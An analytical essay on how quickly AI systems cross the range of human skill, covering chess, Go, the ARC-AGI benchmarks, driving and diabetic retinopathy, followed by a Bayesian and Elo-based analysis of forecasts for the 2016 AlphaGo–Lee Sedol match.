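### From board games to general AI

In 2015, Grace used this kind of evidence to argue that general AI will also pass through the human range gradually. Besides chess and Go, she mentioned backgammon, which took about two decades, and poker. As far as she could tell, machine translation and driving were also moving gradually through the range of human skill.

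She extends her argument from single tasks to general ability by averaging. If general ability is a combination of many narrow skills, and each crosses the human range slowly and at a different time, their average will probably not rise much faster than the skills do. For example, if there are ten skills, each takes 30 years to cross, and a new one enters the human range every two years, then the last enters 18 years after the first and the whole set takes 48 years. If each skill took only three years, the whole set would still take 21. Progress can therefore be fast on individual tasks and slow overall, as long as the tasks don't all enter the human range at the same time.

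That condition may fail if a single system learns many skills together. Grace considered this and replied that it isn't clear why a more general method should progress faster than narrow AI. This was reasonable in 2015, when hardly any general systems existed.

She also gave reasons to doubt her inference. Programs for chess, Go, poker and backgammon use different algorithms, but the problems are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions. She knew of a few tasks on which AI had crossed the human range in years rather than decades, such as arithmetic and some perceptual tasks and board games, though she thought these were particularly easy or narrow. Faster hardware may also have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more training data might drive progress in general AI. Human thinking may also gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do.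 AI Impacts adds that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI began to improve itself.

### Puzzles that AI crossed in months

Her doubt about what drives progress looks especially relevant today. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, is a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge or language and are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

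On the first version, ARC-AGI-1, progress was slow for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning program of 2020 solved 20% of the puzzles and that the best score was still around 34% in early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with a much larger budget of roughly $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues credit methods that let a system adapt while it works on a puzzle, for example by searching through possible solutions. This change of method took AI past the nominal human baseline within months, after four years in which extra hardware alone had brought little improvement.

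On ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, AI scores rose from near zero to over 80% in less than a year. The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. By December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says such a score had not seemed possible, and still predicts that no system will ever exceed 95%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave a self-reported score of 95.0% for the company's new model.

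How long AI took to cross the human range on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which estimate of the average human score one uses. When the benchmark came out, the ARC Prize Foundation said its human test-takers averaged 60%, at a cost of $17 per puzzle (Johnivan, 2025, *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*). The technical paper gives 66% if one counts each test grid separately and 75% if one averages over puzzles. The LessWrong post argues that easier training puzzles inflate the 75% and that the true figure is about 53%.

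The choice of human baseline changes the crossing date by only two or three months here. In late 2025 the company Poetiq had Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). AI had then just passed the lowest estimate of the human average, though it still cost more per puzzle than people did. By February 2026 it had passed every estimate. AI took nine months to go from scores indistinguishable from noise to scores clearly above the average test-taker's.

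The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with the puzzle games described earlier. A system gets full marks if it finishes every level about as efficiently as the official baseline, the upper-median first-time player. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI score was about 0.5% in spring 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes forward through a game, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. So AI either matched a fairly good first-time player in under six months or was still some way short, depending on which software we allow.

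### Why short benchmark crossings can mislead

None of these benchmarks shows how quickly AI passed the best person. ARC Prize lists a human score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2, but no individual achieved it. The score means that at least two people solved each puzzle, which the foundation ensured by dropping puzzles that fewer than two of its roughly nine or ten testers could solve. *H-ARC (2024)* similarly found that 98.8% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were solved by at least one of about ten randomly chosen people online. A score of 95% is far above the average tester's and below such a panel's, but the best single person's score is unknown.

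Percentages also hide differences in skill near the top. If we treat each puzzle as an opponent and use the Elo formula, a 10.4-percentage-point rise is worth about 73 Elo points to a system that starts at 50%, but about 216 to one that starts at 84.6%. Once everyone scores close to 100%, their scores can no longer be used to compare their skill. Chollet and colleagues saw this with ARC-AGI-1, where people at the upper end of human ability solved over 97% of the tasks without much effort.

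The human averages may be too low as well. Testers for ARC-AGI-2 got $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The LessWrong post points out that they could earn the most by quickly skipping hard puzzles, so they might have solved more of them if they had taken their time. This incentive doesn't apply to AI systems, and the expensive ones use a lot of computing power on each puzzle.

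Developers can also train towards a benchmark, on purpose or by accident. ARC-AGI puzzles reach language models as grids of numbers, and the test's designers chose which colour each number stands for. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC-AGI or the colours, the model used the right colour names in its reasoning. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, but can't tell how much this helped. ARC-AGI-1 also leaked information through its scores. Its organisers used the same 100 hidden puzzles in competitions for four years and gave out about 10,000 scores, and competitors could learn a little from each one about what worked.

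The tasks we hear about are also biased toward shorter crossings than average. Researchers have little reason to build a benchmark for something AI won't manage for another thirty years, and the benchmarks that attract attention and prize money tend to be those where progress seems possible. Progress in robotic grasping, by contrast, was slow. AI Impacts quotes an old estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that it had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in twenty years. As far as AI Impacts could tell, robots had reached the slow and fumbling end of the human range on some tasks but were nowhere near crossing it, so there is no crossing time to report.

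Recent start dates also skew the record toward fast crossings. If AI first reached the bottom of the human range on a task in 2022 and finished crossing it by 2026, the crossing took at most four years. Slower crossings that began in 2022 are still under way, so they aren't in the record yet. The five measured crossings from 2020 are less affected because most began decades earlier.

These problems make the short benchmark times poor estimates of how long AI takes to cross the whole human range. But they can't account for the change in pace on the ARC puzzles. AI scores on ARC-AGI-2, which was designed to be hard for the AI of its day, still rose from almost nothing to well above every proposed human average in nine months.

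### Driving and eye disease

Progress has been much slower on some practical tasks. In 2015, Grace described automated driving as moving gradually through the human range, and two years later Alexander still placed it between the worst and the best human drivers. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It reports fewer injury crashes per mile than the average for human drivers in the areas it serves, but that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody has established when, or if, self-driving cars became better than a careful, sober and experienced driver in all the conditions that driver can handle. If they have not yet done so, this crossing has lasted more than a decade.

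Automated cars are hard to compare with human drivers partly because the most serious accidents are rare. American roads see about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet of automated cars with exactly that death rate would have a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. Even a couple of hundred million miles without a death would therefore be only moderately strong evidence that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and distinguishing them from the best drivers would take far longer. Chess programs can be tested much faster, since one can play a thousand games in an afternoon.

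AI's progress in detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, has been slow, even though it started close to expert level. Doctors judge such a test by its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it clears. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, takes the average of 14 eye doctors as the expert level, with 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it missed fewer diseased eyes than the doctors but raised more false alarms.

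Later programs had trouble identifying both diseased and healthy eyes accurately. One from 2013 caught 97% of diseased eyes but cleared only 59% of healthy ones. In 2016 Google's program caught 97.5% of diseased eyes and cleared 93.4% of healthy ones, about as accurate as the eight doctors in its study. Johnson puts the time taken at about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart.

Google's result didn't settle how well such programs work in everyday use. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. Research images usually resemble a program's training images more than clinic images do, so when AI crosses the human range may depend on whose patients are in the test.

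Driving and diagnosis count against the idea that AI always improves quickly once it is close to expert level. Both involve rare events and variable conditions that are expensive to test, whereas each ARC puzzle has one correct answer that a computer can check immediately.

The table lists the crossing times with the landmarks behind them.

| Task | Landmarks | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) to above the highest human rating (2006) | 49 | AI Impacts |
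| Chess | Professional, at 2,200 points, to above the highest human rating | 12–16, estimated | AI Impacts; *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) to best human (2017) | Over 30 | Grace |
| English draughts | Beginner (1956–1961) to about level with the best human (1994) | 33–38 | AI Impacts |
| StarCraft | Beginner (1998) to high professional (2018) | 20 | Korzekwa |
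| ImageNet | Untrained person (2012) to practised annotator (2015) | 3 | AI Impacts |
| Limit hold 'em poker | Above average (1997) to unbeatable (2015) | 18 | *AI Performance on Human Tasks* |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Near expert (1996) to expert (2016) | 20 | Johnson |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Near zero (May 2025) to above the average tester (February 2026) | 0.75 | Chollet and colleagues; *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |
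| ARC-AGI-3 | Near zero (March 2026) to about the official baseline, with added software (September 2026) | Under 0.5 | *ARC-AGI-3*; ARC Prize |
| Automated driving | Within the human range (by 2015) to best drivers | No agreed end date | Grace |

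## Forecasting a match from an uncertain skill gap

A match happens on a single date, so a forecaster has to guess how strong the program will be on that day. Many people tried this before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, and some explained why they thought a close match was unlikely. AlphaGo won the five-game match 4–1 (Fortune, 2016).

### What people knew in January

On 27 January, six weeks before the match, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui the previous October. AlphaGo won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. Many news reports left this out, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016).

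A commenter on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, collected the ratings. The website Go Ratings had Fan at 2,916 and Lee at 3,515, and DeepMind's paper put the October version of AlphaGo at about 3,140. AlphaGo was 224 points ahead of Fan and 375 behind Lee. A player with a 224-point lead should win about 78% of games. AlphaGo had won eight of its ten games against Fan, so its rating looks about right if the informal games count.

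The gap to Lee was less certain than it looked, because DeepMind had tied its scale to Fan's rating, and any error in that rating carried over to AlphaGo's. In the Go forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, seigenblues and Solomon disagreed about how much to trust these numbers. Solomon thought people were exaggerating the gap between Fan and Lee, because the same website ranked a little-known Western player above several famous professionals. Another member replied that this player had only five rated games and that no other Western player was above 3,000, so Fan was still far behind Lee.

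Nobody outside DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October, but Brundage tried to estimate part of the improvement. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware at two seconds a move, and AlphaGo's rating rose from around 2,200 on the smallest machine to well over 3,000 on the largest. Brundage extended this trend to about five minutes a move, closer to the conditions of the match, and estimated a rating of roughly 3,500. More computing time per move might therefore raise AlphaGo to Lee's level even without better software.

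Brundage warned that his estimate assumed constant returns to hardware. seigenblues had already noticed that the returns were shrinking, since the version with 280 graphics processors was only slightly stronger than the one with 112. Another forum member put the gain from the last hundred or so processors at 28 points, from 3,140 to 3,168. Brundage's estimate was probably too optimistic about hardware, but it didn't include any improvements DeepMind might have made to the software.

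### The forecasts

Most Go players expected Lee to win easily. Lee judged from the October games that the program played like a top amateur and predicted a crushing victory, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective. Professionals gave the program a 5–10% chance in each game, according to *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a University of Toronto interview with Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo. In the Go forum's poll, 80 of 113 voters expected Lee to win, 64 of them by 5–0 or 4–1. Only 12 voted for the actual result, a 4–1 win for AlphaGo.

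Kierulf was less sure in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*. He was confident that the October version of AlphaGo was weaker than Lee, but he listed several ways to improve it in five months, such as training it on 100 million positions instead of 30 million. He guessed that Lee would lose a game or two but win the match.

People who followed AI more than Go were more optimistic about AlphaGo. The day before the match, Brundage gave it "a very good chance", partly because DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, seemed confident and could compare the current version with October's. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance that day, and those on Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave it 64%. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98% from 571 people, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already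 won two games.

These figures later came up in a dispute over whether good forecasters had missed a leap in AI. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance, and he cited this as an example of such a miss. A reader checked and found the 65% and 64%, both fairly stable since early February. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can forecast on those sites and that he had meant superforecasters. At least one superforecaster told other users of Good Judgment Open that he put AlphaGo's chance at 10%, and later at 5%. But one person's forecast doesn't show what superforecasters as a group believed, and both crowds had favored AlphaGo, which won.

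The January news about Fan had surprised forecasters more. In December 2015, a Metaculus question by Adrian (2015), *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, asked about any professional rather than Lee. The forecast rose from about 30% before the news to 90% afterwards. Experts had also disagreed for years about when this would happen. The Go programmer Rémi Coulom guessed in 2014 that it might take ten more years, but Brundage points out that another programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years, which was only about a year too early.

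### From one game to five

The commenter who collected the ratings entered 3,140 and 3,515 into an Elo calculator, which gave AlphaGo a 10% chance. He treated this as AlphaGo's chance of winning the match, added five percentage points for improvement since October, and then raised his forecast to 25% because the crowd's forecast was 55%.

But an Elo calculator gives the chance of winning one game. To win the match, AlphaGo needed at least three wins in five. There are ten ways to choose which three games it wins, five ways to choose four and one way to win them all. If the games are independent and *p* is its win probability in each, its chance of winning the match is:

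P(match) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A gap of 375 points gives *p* = 0.103, and the three terms add up to 0.009. Based on the ratings, the October version had about a 1% chance of winning the match, a tenth of the commenter's estimate. The professionals' estimate of 5–10% per game implies a 0.1–0.9% chance of winning the match.

Correcting this mistake would still have made his forecast worse. The 1% applied to the October version of AlphaGo, and the program had improved since then. He expected little improvement, and his mistake happened to offset some of that underestimate.

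A five-game match magnifies differences in skill, as the following table shows. The last three columns give the chance of each final score, regardless of who wins, if the players complete all five games as AlphaGo and Lee did.

| Lead in Elo points | Leader wins a game | Leader wins the match | 3–2 | 4–1 | 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 100 | 64% | 75% | 53% | 36% | 11% |
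| 200 | 76% | 91% | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| 400 | 91% | 99% | 7% | 31% | 62% |

A 3–2 score is common between equal players and rare between players 400 points apart. The chance of a 4–1 score is between 31% and 41% in every row, so that score is weak evidence of how far apart two players are.

The table applies only when the gap is known. A forecaster who is unsure of the gap has to work out the chance of a win at each possible gap, then average the results, weighting each by how likely that gap seems. Two people can therefore agree on who will probably win but disagree widely about the score. The crowd's 65% forecast for AlphaGo is compatible with very different views of the gap. Someone certain that AlphaGo was 57 points ahead of Lee would give it a 65% chance of winning the match and put the chance of a 3–2 score at 59%. Someone who thought AlphaGo was either 400 points ahead or 400 behind,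 with a 65% chance of being ahead, would give it nearly the same chance of winning the match but put the chance of a 3–2 score at only 7%.

Once play began, forecasters quickly came to believe the gap was large. After two games, 73 people answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and together gave him a 25% chance; he went on to win the fourth game. A player 400 Elo points behind would have the same 25% chance of winning at least one of three games.

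### Why a close match seemed unlikely

While the first game still looked undecided, Yudkowsky tweeted that what would surprise him most was "for either player to win by three games instead of four or five". The wording is ambiguous, but it makes more sense if he was counting the winner's games rather than the margin, because a five-game match can only end with a margin of one, three or five. In that case, he would have been surprised by 3–2 and expected 4–1 or 5–0. If he did mean the margin, the actual result, 4–1, was the one he had called most surprising.

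His reason supports the second reading. He thought "a nearly even fight" improbable because DeepMind had picked the date in advance. Such a fight often ends 3–2, so the 4–1 result is consistent with his argument. But it is only weak evidence for it, because 4–1 is also quite likely between equal players.

CutFirstThinkLater, a member of the Go forum, had made a similar argument before the match. AlphaGo seemed to improve much faster than people do, so its strength was unlikely to be very close to Lee's at any given time. Top professionals are close in strength, just as top sprinters are close in speed, because they are all near a biological limit that doesn't apply to a machine. He added that the stronger player wins more reliably in Go than in chess, so a gap only slightly larger than the one between top professionals would make the result lopsided.

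He considered a 4–1 win for Lee most likely and a 5–0 win for AlphaGo second. But he would have bet on AlphaGo winning 5–0, because he thought almost everybody was underestimating its chances. He was wrong about the most likely winner but right that people who expected Lee to win easily should also have considered an easy win for AlphaGo. His sprinter comparison also explains why experience of human tournaments is misleading here. Lee's usual opponents had all got close to the same limit over many years, while AlphaGo was on its way past it.

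Brundage saw a similar pattern in AlphaGo's hardware tests, where more hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional level. This suggested to him that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range. Programs that played Atari video games had also been roughly level with people only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. He speculated that if somebody had built AlphaGo ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have taken it directly from amateur to superhuman.

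This kind of forecast doesn't depend on how close the individual games look. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) described the players as neck and neck in the first game, and some professionals thought Lee had been ahead for part of the early games. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo picks moves to maximise its chance of winning, however small the margin, so a board can look balanced to people when the program is almost certain to win. During the third game he suspected it could beat Lee even after giving him a one-stone handicap. He became less confident of this after Lee won the fourth.

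### How long a program stays near even

The near-even range is 400 Elo points wide. If the opponent doesn't improve and the program does so at a steady pace, then:

time in near-even range = 400 Elo points / rate of progress

*Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, notes that an exponential scale could replace Elo and make exactly the same predictions. Chess progress that looks linear in Elo would look exponential on the new scale. The time spent in the near-even range would be the same on both scales, because the range starts and ends at fixed chances of winning.

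*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives ratings of 3,144 for the AlphaGo version that beat Fan in October 2015 and 3,739 for the one that beat Lee in March 2016. That is a gain of 595 points in five months, or 119 a month. At that rate, gaining 400 points takes 3.4 months. A DeepMind chart (2017) shows the same versions at about 3,100 and 3,700, which gives 3.3 months.

The program seems to have kept improving at this pace after the match. AlphaGo Master, a version that beat top professionals online around New Year 2017, has a rating of 4,858. The program had gained 1,119 points in about ten months, or 112 a month.

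These ratings, like those of most programs, depend heavily on games between programs. Maddison says it is hard to know whether such measurements are accurate until a program plays a strong human. If AlphaGo's ratings exaggerate how much it improved against people, it spent more than three or four months in the near-even range.

CITP puts the historical pace of chess programs at about 50 points a year. At that pace, a program would spend eight years in the near-even range. It would spend a little over nine years there at AI Impacts' long-run average of 43 points a year, and about seven at the 58 points a year that home computer programs gained. All three periods are more than twenty times as long as AlphaGo's.

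That difference explains much of the disagreement before the match. The pessimistic superforecaster on Good Judgment Open argued that chess computers took nine years to go from first beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, so five months for a similar leap was "really ambitious". This was a reasonable estimate from chess, because at the chess rate of 50 points a year, AlphaGo would have needed seven and a half years to make up its 375 points. He also borrowed an argument for slow progress from the professional Myungwan Kim, who said that a program that mostly plays against itself will stop improving unless it gets games against top professionals. AlphaGo turned out to be improving almost thirty times as fast as chess programs had.

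Yudkowsky erred in the other direction when he wrote that Go programs had been about as good as the best humans for a week in late January. A table in *AlphaZero paper published in journal*, a forum thread, puts Lee and other top players at about 3,600 on DeepMind's scale. If AlphaGo improved steadily from October to March, it came within 200 points of Lee in mid-December and overtook him around the beginning of February. Yudkowsky was therefore about right about when AlphaGo drew level, but at that rate it gained only about 28 points in a week, much too little to go from a clear underdog to a clear favourite.

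On the same figures, AlphaGo was only 139 points ahead of Lee when the match started. That lead is still inside the near-even range, and it implies that AlphaGo would win 69% of games, with a 46% chance of a 3–2 score. With Lee's January rating of 3,515 instead, the lead was 224 points, just outside the range, and the chance of 3–2 falls to 29%. DeepMind published the later rating only in 2017, so no forecast could have used it. But it suggests that the skill gap was smaller than Yudkowsky's argument led people to expect, even though the score was no closer than they would have expected.

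AlphaGo's pace may also be unusual. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that Go programs could improve so much because hardly anyone had invested in them before. Brundage's description of the project fits this. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, far more than earlier Go programs he knew of, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Where companies already spend heavily, there is less room for a sudden increase in effort. If systems improve more slowly as a result, they will stay close to human level for longer.

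### When the challenger picks the date

Fast progress makes the near-even period short, but it doesn't by itself make a close match unlikely. If DeepMind had known that AlphaGo would gain exactly 119 points a month, it could have scheduled a match for the day the two players were equal. Yudkowsky's argument also requires the challenger to set the date before knowing how strong the program will be that day.

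Suppose a forecaster in January thought that AlphaGo would gain between 0 and 1,200 points from October to March, with every amount equally likely. On match day the program could be anywhere from 375 points behind Lee to 825 ahead. It would be in the near-even range only if it had gained between 175 and 575 points, and the chance of that is 400/1,200, or one in three. Averaged over all the possible gaps, AlphaGo wins 69% of the time, close to the crowd's 65%, and the score is 3–2 about 23% of the time.

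Even knowing very little about AlphaGo's strength, this forecaster should expect a 3–2 score nearly one time in four, so that result would be mildly surprising. Yudkowsky's stronger language fits only someone who considers a much wider range of skill gaps possible, or who thinks the middle of the range is less likely than the ends.

The argument hardly works for a chess program that gains 50 points a year. Such a program gains about 21 points in five months, so if it is level with the champion when the organisers choose the date, it will still be nearly level at the match, and a close result won't depend on lucky timing.

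AlphaGo's match also may not have met the fixed-date condition well. DeepMind challenged Lee publicly in late January, and an article quoted on Good Judgment Open on 5 February reported that the match was official and would start on 9 March. By the announcement, AlphaGo had been improving for well over three months. At its average pace, it would gain only about 165 more points before the match. DeepMind could test its newest version against October's, so it knew much more about the program's progress than the public did.

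DeepMind still didn't know how the program would do against Lee. According to Maddison, the team knew AlphaGo's strength in October from the games against Fan, but could not calibrate the new version against a player as strong as Lee. Internal tests, he says, nevertheless made them confident. The people who set the match date therefore did so before the most important test, but they had good reason to think they would be competitive.

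Some observers treated the choice of date as evidence of DeepMind's chances. A user of Good Judgment Open asked the superforecaster why DeepMind would choose March over April or May, and offer a million-dollar prize, if it had only a 5% chance of winning. The superforecaster didn't want to read much into DeepMind's actions. Kierulf expected a much stronger program in March because Google had picked both the opponent and the timing and had expressed confidence. The prize is weaker evidence than the date. A member of the Go forum pointed out that a million dollars is very little to Google, and that the announcement had already earned it more than that in publicity.

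The user's argument about the date is sound, and it can change a forecast a lot. The earlier forecaster thought any gain up to 1,200 points was equally likely. If she becomes sure that DeepMind would only challenge Lee with a program that would at least equal him by March, she can rule out every gap below zero. That raises AlphaGo's chance of winning the match from 69% to 93% and lowers the chance of a 3–2 score from 23% to about 18%. But nobody could be that sure, because companies can be overconfident and may accept a likely defeat for publicity.

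If the challenger waits until it expects to win, the chance of a close match depends on how long it waits. A company might issue its challenge as soon as its program is level with the champion, six weeks before the match. If the program then improves as fast as AlphaGo did, it will be about 165 points ahead on match day, with an 86% chance of winning the match and a 40% chance of a 3–2 score. If the company instead waits until it is sure of a 400-point lead on match day, the chance of a 3–2 score drops to 7%. Close matches are therefore more common with an impatient challenger than they would be on random dates, and rarer with a cautious one.

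## A two-peaked prior over skill and how results update it

A forecaster could have a two-peaked prior, with most of its weight on win probabilities near 0 and near 1, for either of two reasons. She may think near-equal skill is less likely than a clear lead for either side, which is a claim about how AI develops. Or she may consider a very wide range of skill gaps possible, which only reflects how little she knows. Either belief could make a 3–2 score as surprising to her as it would have been to Yudkowsky.

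### Two peaks in skill

A forecaster might expect the dip if the program's strength depended on one yes-or-no question, such as whether a new training method had worked. The program would then be either far ahead of the champion or far behind. The person in the previous section who put AlphaGo either 400 points ahead of Lee or 400 behind thought this way.

CutFirstThinkLater's forecast also had this shape. The two scores he thought most likely, 4–1 to Lee and 5–0 to AlphaGo, are near opposite ends of the possible range, so he must have thought the scores between them less likely. A mixture of two scenarios produces this pattern. For example, a 65% chance that Lee leads by 240 points and a 35% chance that AlphaGo leads by 400 give 4–1 to Lee a probability of 27%, 5–0 to AlphaGo 22%, and every other score less.

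There was little evidence for such a dip in AlphaGo's case. DeepMind's hardware tests had produced versions at many levels between amateur and professional, and nobody outside the company knew of any one factor that would determine how strong the March version was. But the argument for a lopsided match doesn't depend on the dip, because ordinary uncertainty about the skill gap can produce two peaks in win probability.

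### How one peak becomes two

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that the two players are equally skilled, and she thinks a gap in either direction is less likely the larger it is. Her prior on the skill gap is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred at zero.

The win probability *p* changes less per point as the gap grows. Going from 0 to 100 points raises *p* from 50% to 64%, but going from 700 to 800 raises it only from 98.3% to 99.0%. All large gaps therefore give values of *p* in a narrow range near 0 or 1. If the bell curve is wide enough, so much of the probability falls in those two ranges that the curve for *p* has a peak near each end and a dip in the middle.

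To find out how wide is wide enough, it helps to measure the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds on the AI. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points. Let *x* be the gap in log-odds and f(*x*) the height of the bell curve at that gap. Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, give the resulting height of the curve for *p*:

density of p = f(x) / (p(1 − p))

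The division corrects for the crowding. It multiplies the bell curve by 4 at *p* = 0.5 and by about 101 at *p* = 0.99. As *p* moves away from the middle, f(*x*) falls and the multiplier rises, so the shape depends on which changes faster.

Near the middle, the comparison is simple. If *s* is the standard deviation of the bell curve in log-odds, the logarithm of f(*x*) falls by *x*²/(2*s*²). The logarithm of the multiplier rises by approximately *x*²/4. The multiplier wins, and the middle becomes a dip, if:

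1/4 > 1/(2s²), or s > √2

If someone's prior on the skill gap is a bell curve centered on zero, her prior on the win probability has two peaks when the standard deviation is above √2 in log-odds (about 246 Elo points). This is true even though she thinks an exactly equal match is more likely than any other single gap.

When a program improves quickly, a small uncertainty about timing is enough to reach the 246-point threshold. AlphaGo gained about 119 points a month, so a forecaster would reach the threshold if her estimate of when it would draw level with Lee was uncertain by about two months. For a chess program that gains 50 points a year, her estimate would have to be uncertain by almost five years.

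But a close match isn't rare under a two-peaked prior, because the peaks are narrow. With a standard deviation of 400 points, the curve for *p* has peaks at 0.5% and 99.5%, each 3.6 times as high as the middle. The forecaster still gives a 38% chance to a gap inside the near-even range and a 26% chance to a 3–2 score. The chance of a 3–2 score falls below 10% only when the standard deviation exceeds about 1,140 points, or almost ten months of progress at AlphaGo's pace.

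The derivation also assumes that she has no favourite. If her bell curve has a standard deviation of 400 points and its centre is more than about 355 points from zero, one of the two peaks disappears. Someone who took the October ratings at face value, which put AlphaGo 375 points behind, would then have a single peak near *p* = 0.

This effect is a known problem among statisticians in other fields. Newman and colleagues describe researchers who wanted a neutral prior for quantities such as an animal's chance of survival, and chose a very wide bell curve on the log-odds. In one example the standard deviations were 25 units, equivalent to over 4,300 Elo points. The resulting "bathtub" prior put most of its probability on the animal almost certainly living or almost certainly dying. A forecaster who tries to be modest by allowing for a huge range of skill gaps is likewise making a bold prediction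 that the score will be near one extreme or the other.

### Three priors to compare

Bell curves are awkward to update by hand. The beta family of priors is much easier, and it covers the same range of shapes. Its symmetrical members have a single setting, *a*:

density of p = C × p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(a − 1)

Here C is the constant that makes the total probability 1. With *a* = 1, both powers are zero, so the prior is Beta(1,1), which is flat and makes every win probability equally likely. With *a* below 1, the density is highest at the two ends. Beta(0.5,0.5) is mildly two-peaked and Beta(0.1,0.1) strongly so.

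Updating works as if each player had already won *a* imaginary games. After the AI has won *w* of *n* real games, the chance that it wins the next is:

P(win next) = (w + a) / (n + 2a)

For the flat prior this becomes (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the rule of succession that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found in the eighteenth century. A forecaster with a small *a* starts with hardly any imaginary games, so the first real one changes her forecast a lot. After a single win, the AI's chance of winning the next game is 67% under the flat prior and 92% under Beta(0.1,0.1).

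The table shows what each prior implies about the skill gap and a five-game match. For comparison, it also includes the case of two players known to be equal.

| Prior | Standard deviation of the gap, in Elo points | Gap in near-even range | 5–0 either way | 4–1 to AlphaGo | 3–2 either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be equal | 0 | 100% | 6% | 15.6% | 63% |
| Beta(1,1) | 315 | 52% | 33% | 16.7% | 33% |
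| Beta(0.5,0.5) | 546 | 35% | 49% | 13.7% | 23% |
| Beta(0.1,0.1) | 2,474 | 10% | 83% | 5.0% | 7% |

On the scale of skill, all of these priors have a single peak, at a gap of zero. Even Beta(0.1,0.1) represents extreme uncertainty about the gap, not a belief that equal skill is especially unlikely. Its standard deviation is greater than the 2,080 points between a chess beginner and the highest human rating, and it gives nearly a one-in-three chance that the two players are further apart than that. Hardly anybody who had seen AlphaGo's October games could be this uncertain about its strength. Beta(0.1,0.1) is therefore an extreme version of the idea that AI is seldom close to human level, and evidence against it does not rule out milder versions.

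Yudkowsky's prediction about the score needs only a mildly two-peaked prior. A 3–2 score is the least likely of the three margins whenever *a* is below 1, so anyone with even a slightly two-peaked prior should be most surprised by 3–2. But with Beta(0.5,0.5), a 3–2 score still has a 23% chance.

Most voters in the Go forum's poll were confident that Lee would win and disagreed only about the margin, whereas someone with a flat prior has no idea who is stronger. The spread of predicted scores still looks much like what a flat prior would give. About 31% of voters predicted a 5–0 score for one side or the other, 42% predicted 4–1, and 27% predicted 3–2 or thought the match too close to call. But each voter chose only one score, so the percentages don't show how unsure anybody was.

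### Haldane's prior and the unlabelled jar

As *a* shrinks towards zero, the beta prior approaches a curve proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Statisticians call this Haldane's prior, after the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed it in 1932 to estimate the rates of rare events. But Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, found that the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had derived it in a book published eight months earlier.

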